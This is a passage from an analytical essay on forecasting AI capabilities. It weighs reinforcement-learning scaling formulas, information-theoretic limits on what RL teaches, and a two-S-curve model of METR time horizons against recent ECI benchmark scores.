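Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this cost falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in two to three years. But the same paper finds that much recent benchmark progress required more expensive models, so the first system to reach a milestone may be far too expensive for routine use. A forecast should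 therefore give the price per task along with the date.

Ord's exchange rate also doesn't mean that thinking can fully replace training. R1-Zero learned to use long answers during reinforcement learning, whereas power sampling used many extra tokens on Qwen3 base models without consistently improving their AIME scores. Extra thinking takes relatively little compute in Ord's comparison partly because the models had already learned how to use it.

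### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

If the multiplier runs out, returns to reinforcement learning should level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They modelled the share of problems that a model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning as

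R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For the best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, twice C_mid yields 80% of the possible gain and four times C_mid yields 94%. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely.

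This seems to fit the ceiling model well, but the ceiling depended on the training setup as well as the base model. With one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems raised it too. The curve also describes a single model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested on new problems from the same collection. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve had to flatten eventually. It doesn't show whether training on a new set of harder problems would start another climb. If it would, the forecast needs a term for training environments.

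Pretraining also mattered. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final score using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

Shen and colleagues combined both inputs in one formula. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt followed

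R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term means that models with a lower loss reach a higher level. The second means that, for a given model, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points, and that models with more pretraining gain more from each increase.

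This form matches neither simple hypothesis. Reinforcement learning has its own term, as it should if it adds ability, but the size of that term depends on pretraining. Pretraining loss predicted performance better after a lot of reinforcement learning than after a little, with the absolute rank correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99. The best way to divide a budget also changed as the budget grew. For the smallest model in that comparison, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

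Their mathematics model showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence so far for keeping pretraining loss in the forecast, though all the chess models learned from the same kind of data. Different data can alter coverage without changing loss much, and the formula would not account for that. The formula also has no ceiling, because Shen and colleagues derived it as an approximation to the early part of Khatri's curve, so it will overestimate the gains once a model nears its limit.

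Both formulas have proved reliable only over small increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that each fits existing results almost perfectly, but that extrapolation is highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and is less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues never extrapolated beyond about three times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so a twofold extrapolation reaches only six months ahead, which is short for a timeline forecast.

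### How long the inputs can keep growing

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, so DeepSeek could have increased it about 27-fold before the two were equal. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI calculated that if developers kept making such increases every few months, reinforcement learning compute would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year. It could then grow no faster than total training compute, which grows fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

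The record ECI score shows no slowdown yet. It rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), or about 15 points a year. Developers may not have reached the limit by then, or better methods may have made up for slower growth.

Ord sees a different limit in how little a model learns from each attempt. He makes the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, each token of text gives the model up to 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once it predicts well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole chain of thought and learns only whether it succeeded. If p is the chance of success, that is worth

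−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

Learning whether an attempt is correct provides at most 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens thus provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's attempt of a million tokens provides at most a hundredth of that per token. The 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training could have supplied at most about 660 kilobytes of information about correctness. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining supplied around 4 terabytes.

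The small amount of information that reinforcement learning supplies suggests that most of a reasoning model's knowledge came from pretraining. The gains can still be large, as the success of training only 13 parameters shows, and a model could still gain new abilities in a narrow field, as AlphaZero did at Go. Ord adds that partial credit can supply more than one bit, and that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little.

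Pretraining improved models at thousands of things nobody was aiming for, but Ord expects reinforcement learning to improve mainly what developers train. If he is right, a rising benchmark score will be weaker evidence than it used to be of progress on untrained work, including most of research. The evidence is mixed. Epoch found that reasoning helped on all but about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, which suggests that the gains are fairly broad. But benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so they are a poor test of whether the gains are as narrow as Ord expects.

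### A forecast with two curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned the idea of a multiplier that runs out into a forecast. METR had reported that time horizons double about every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted its data on 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, with

h = γ_1 × b × (1 + γ_2 × r).

Here h is the time horizon, b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. Both b and r are S-shaped functions of the release date, and γ_1 and γ_2 are constants. Because their effects multiply, the product can look like a single exponential for a while if reasoning ability starts rising quickly just as base ability levels off. The fitted base curve passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The forecast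 stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The data provide little information about the base curve on its own. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as a reasoning model, as it does for Epoch, the last non-reasoning model in the data dates from October 2024, a month before the supposed turning point. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to, and that their model has more parameters than METR's. They offer it as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast. A single S-curve fitted the time horizons much better than the two-curve model, but each fit minimised a different kind of error, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. Both curves in the two-curve model depend only on the date, so doubling or halving the budget for reinforcement learning would not change the forecast.

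It is too early to tell from later models whether the plateau forecast is right. The new ECI records in March, April and June 2026 fit both forecasts, because the two hardly differ before July. No model released between then and 13 August beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, and Claude Opus 5 came closest with 161.6. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because growth continued after a gap of more than three months between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores also leave out GPT-6 Astra, which did best on the Erdős conjectures.

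The fitted model can be clearly tested. An S-curve at its midpoint has half its height left to gain, so after June 2026 the reasoning and base factors in the formula can each at most double. If the model is right, the time horizon can therefore never reach four times its June 2026 value. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, it would pass that level in about August 2027.

### Putting the term into the forecast

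Until then, a formula like that of Shen and colleagues is a better starting point than a fixed multiplier. It keeps pretraining loss, gives reinforcement learning its own slope, and lets that slope depend on the base model. A forecaster would have to add a ceiling for each set of training tasks and state how many tokens a model may use per answer. Because nobody knows whether new environments keep raising the ceiling, it makes sense to run the forecast twice, once with the reinforcement learning term levelling off when its compute matches pretraining compute and once with it continuing to grow. For the milestone 42 points away, assumptions like these gave forecasts of 6.2 and 2.7 years.

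Forecasters should also measure the slope on the kind of work they are forecasting. A slope measured on competition mathematics may be a fair guide to progress in proving a given theorem in Lean, but not to progress in choosing which theorem to prove.
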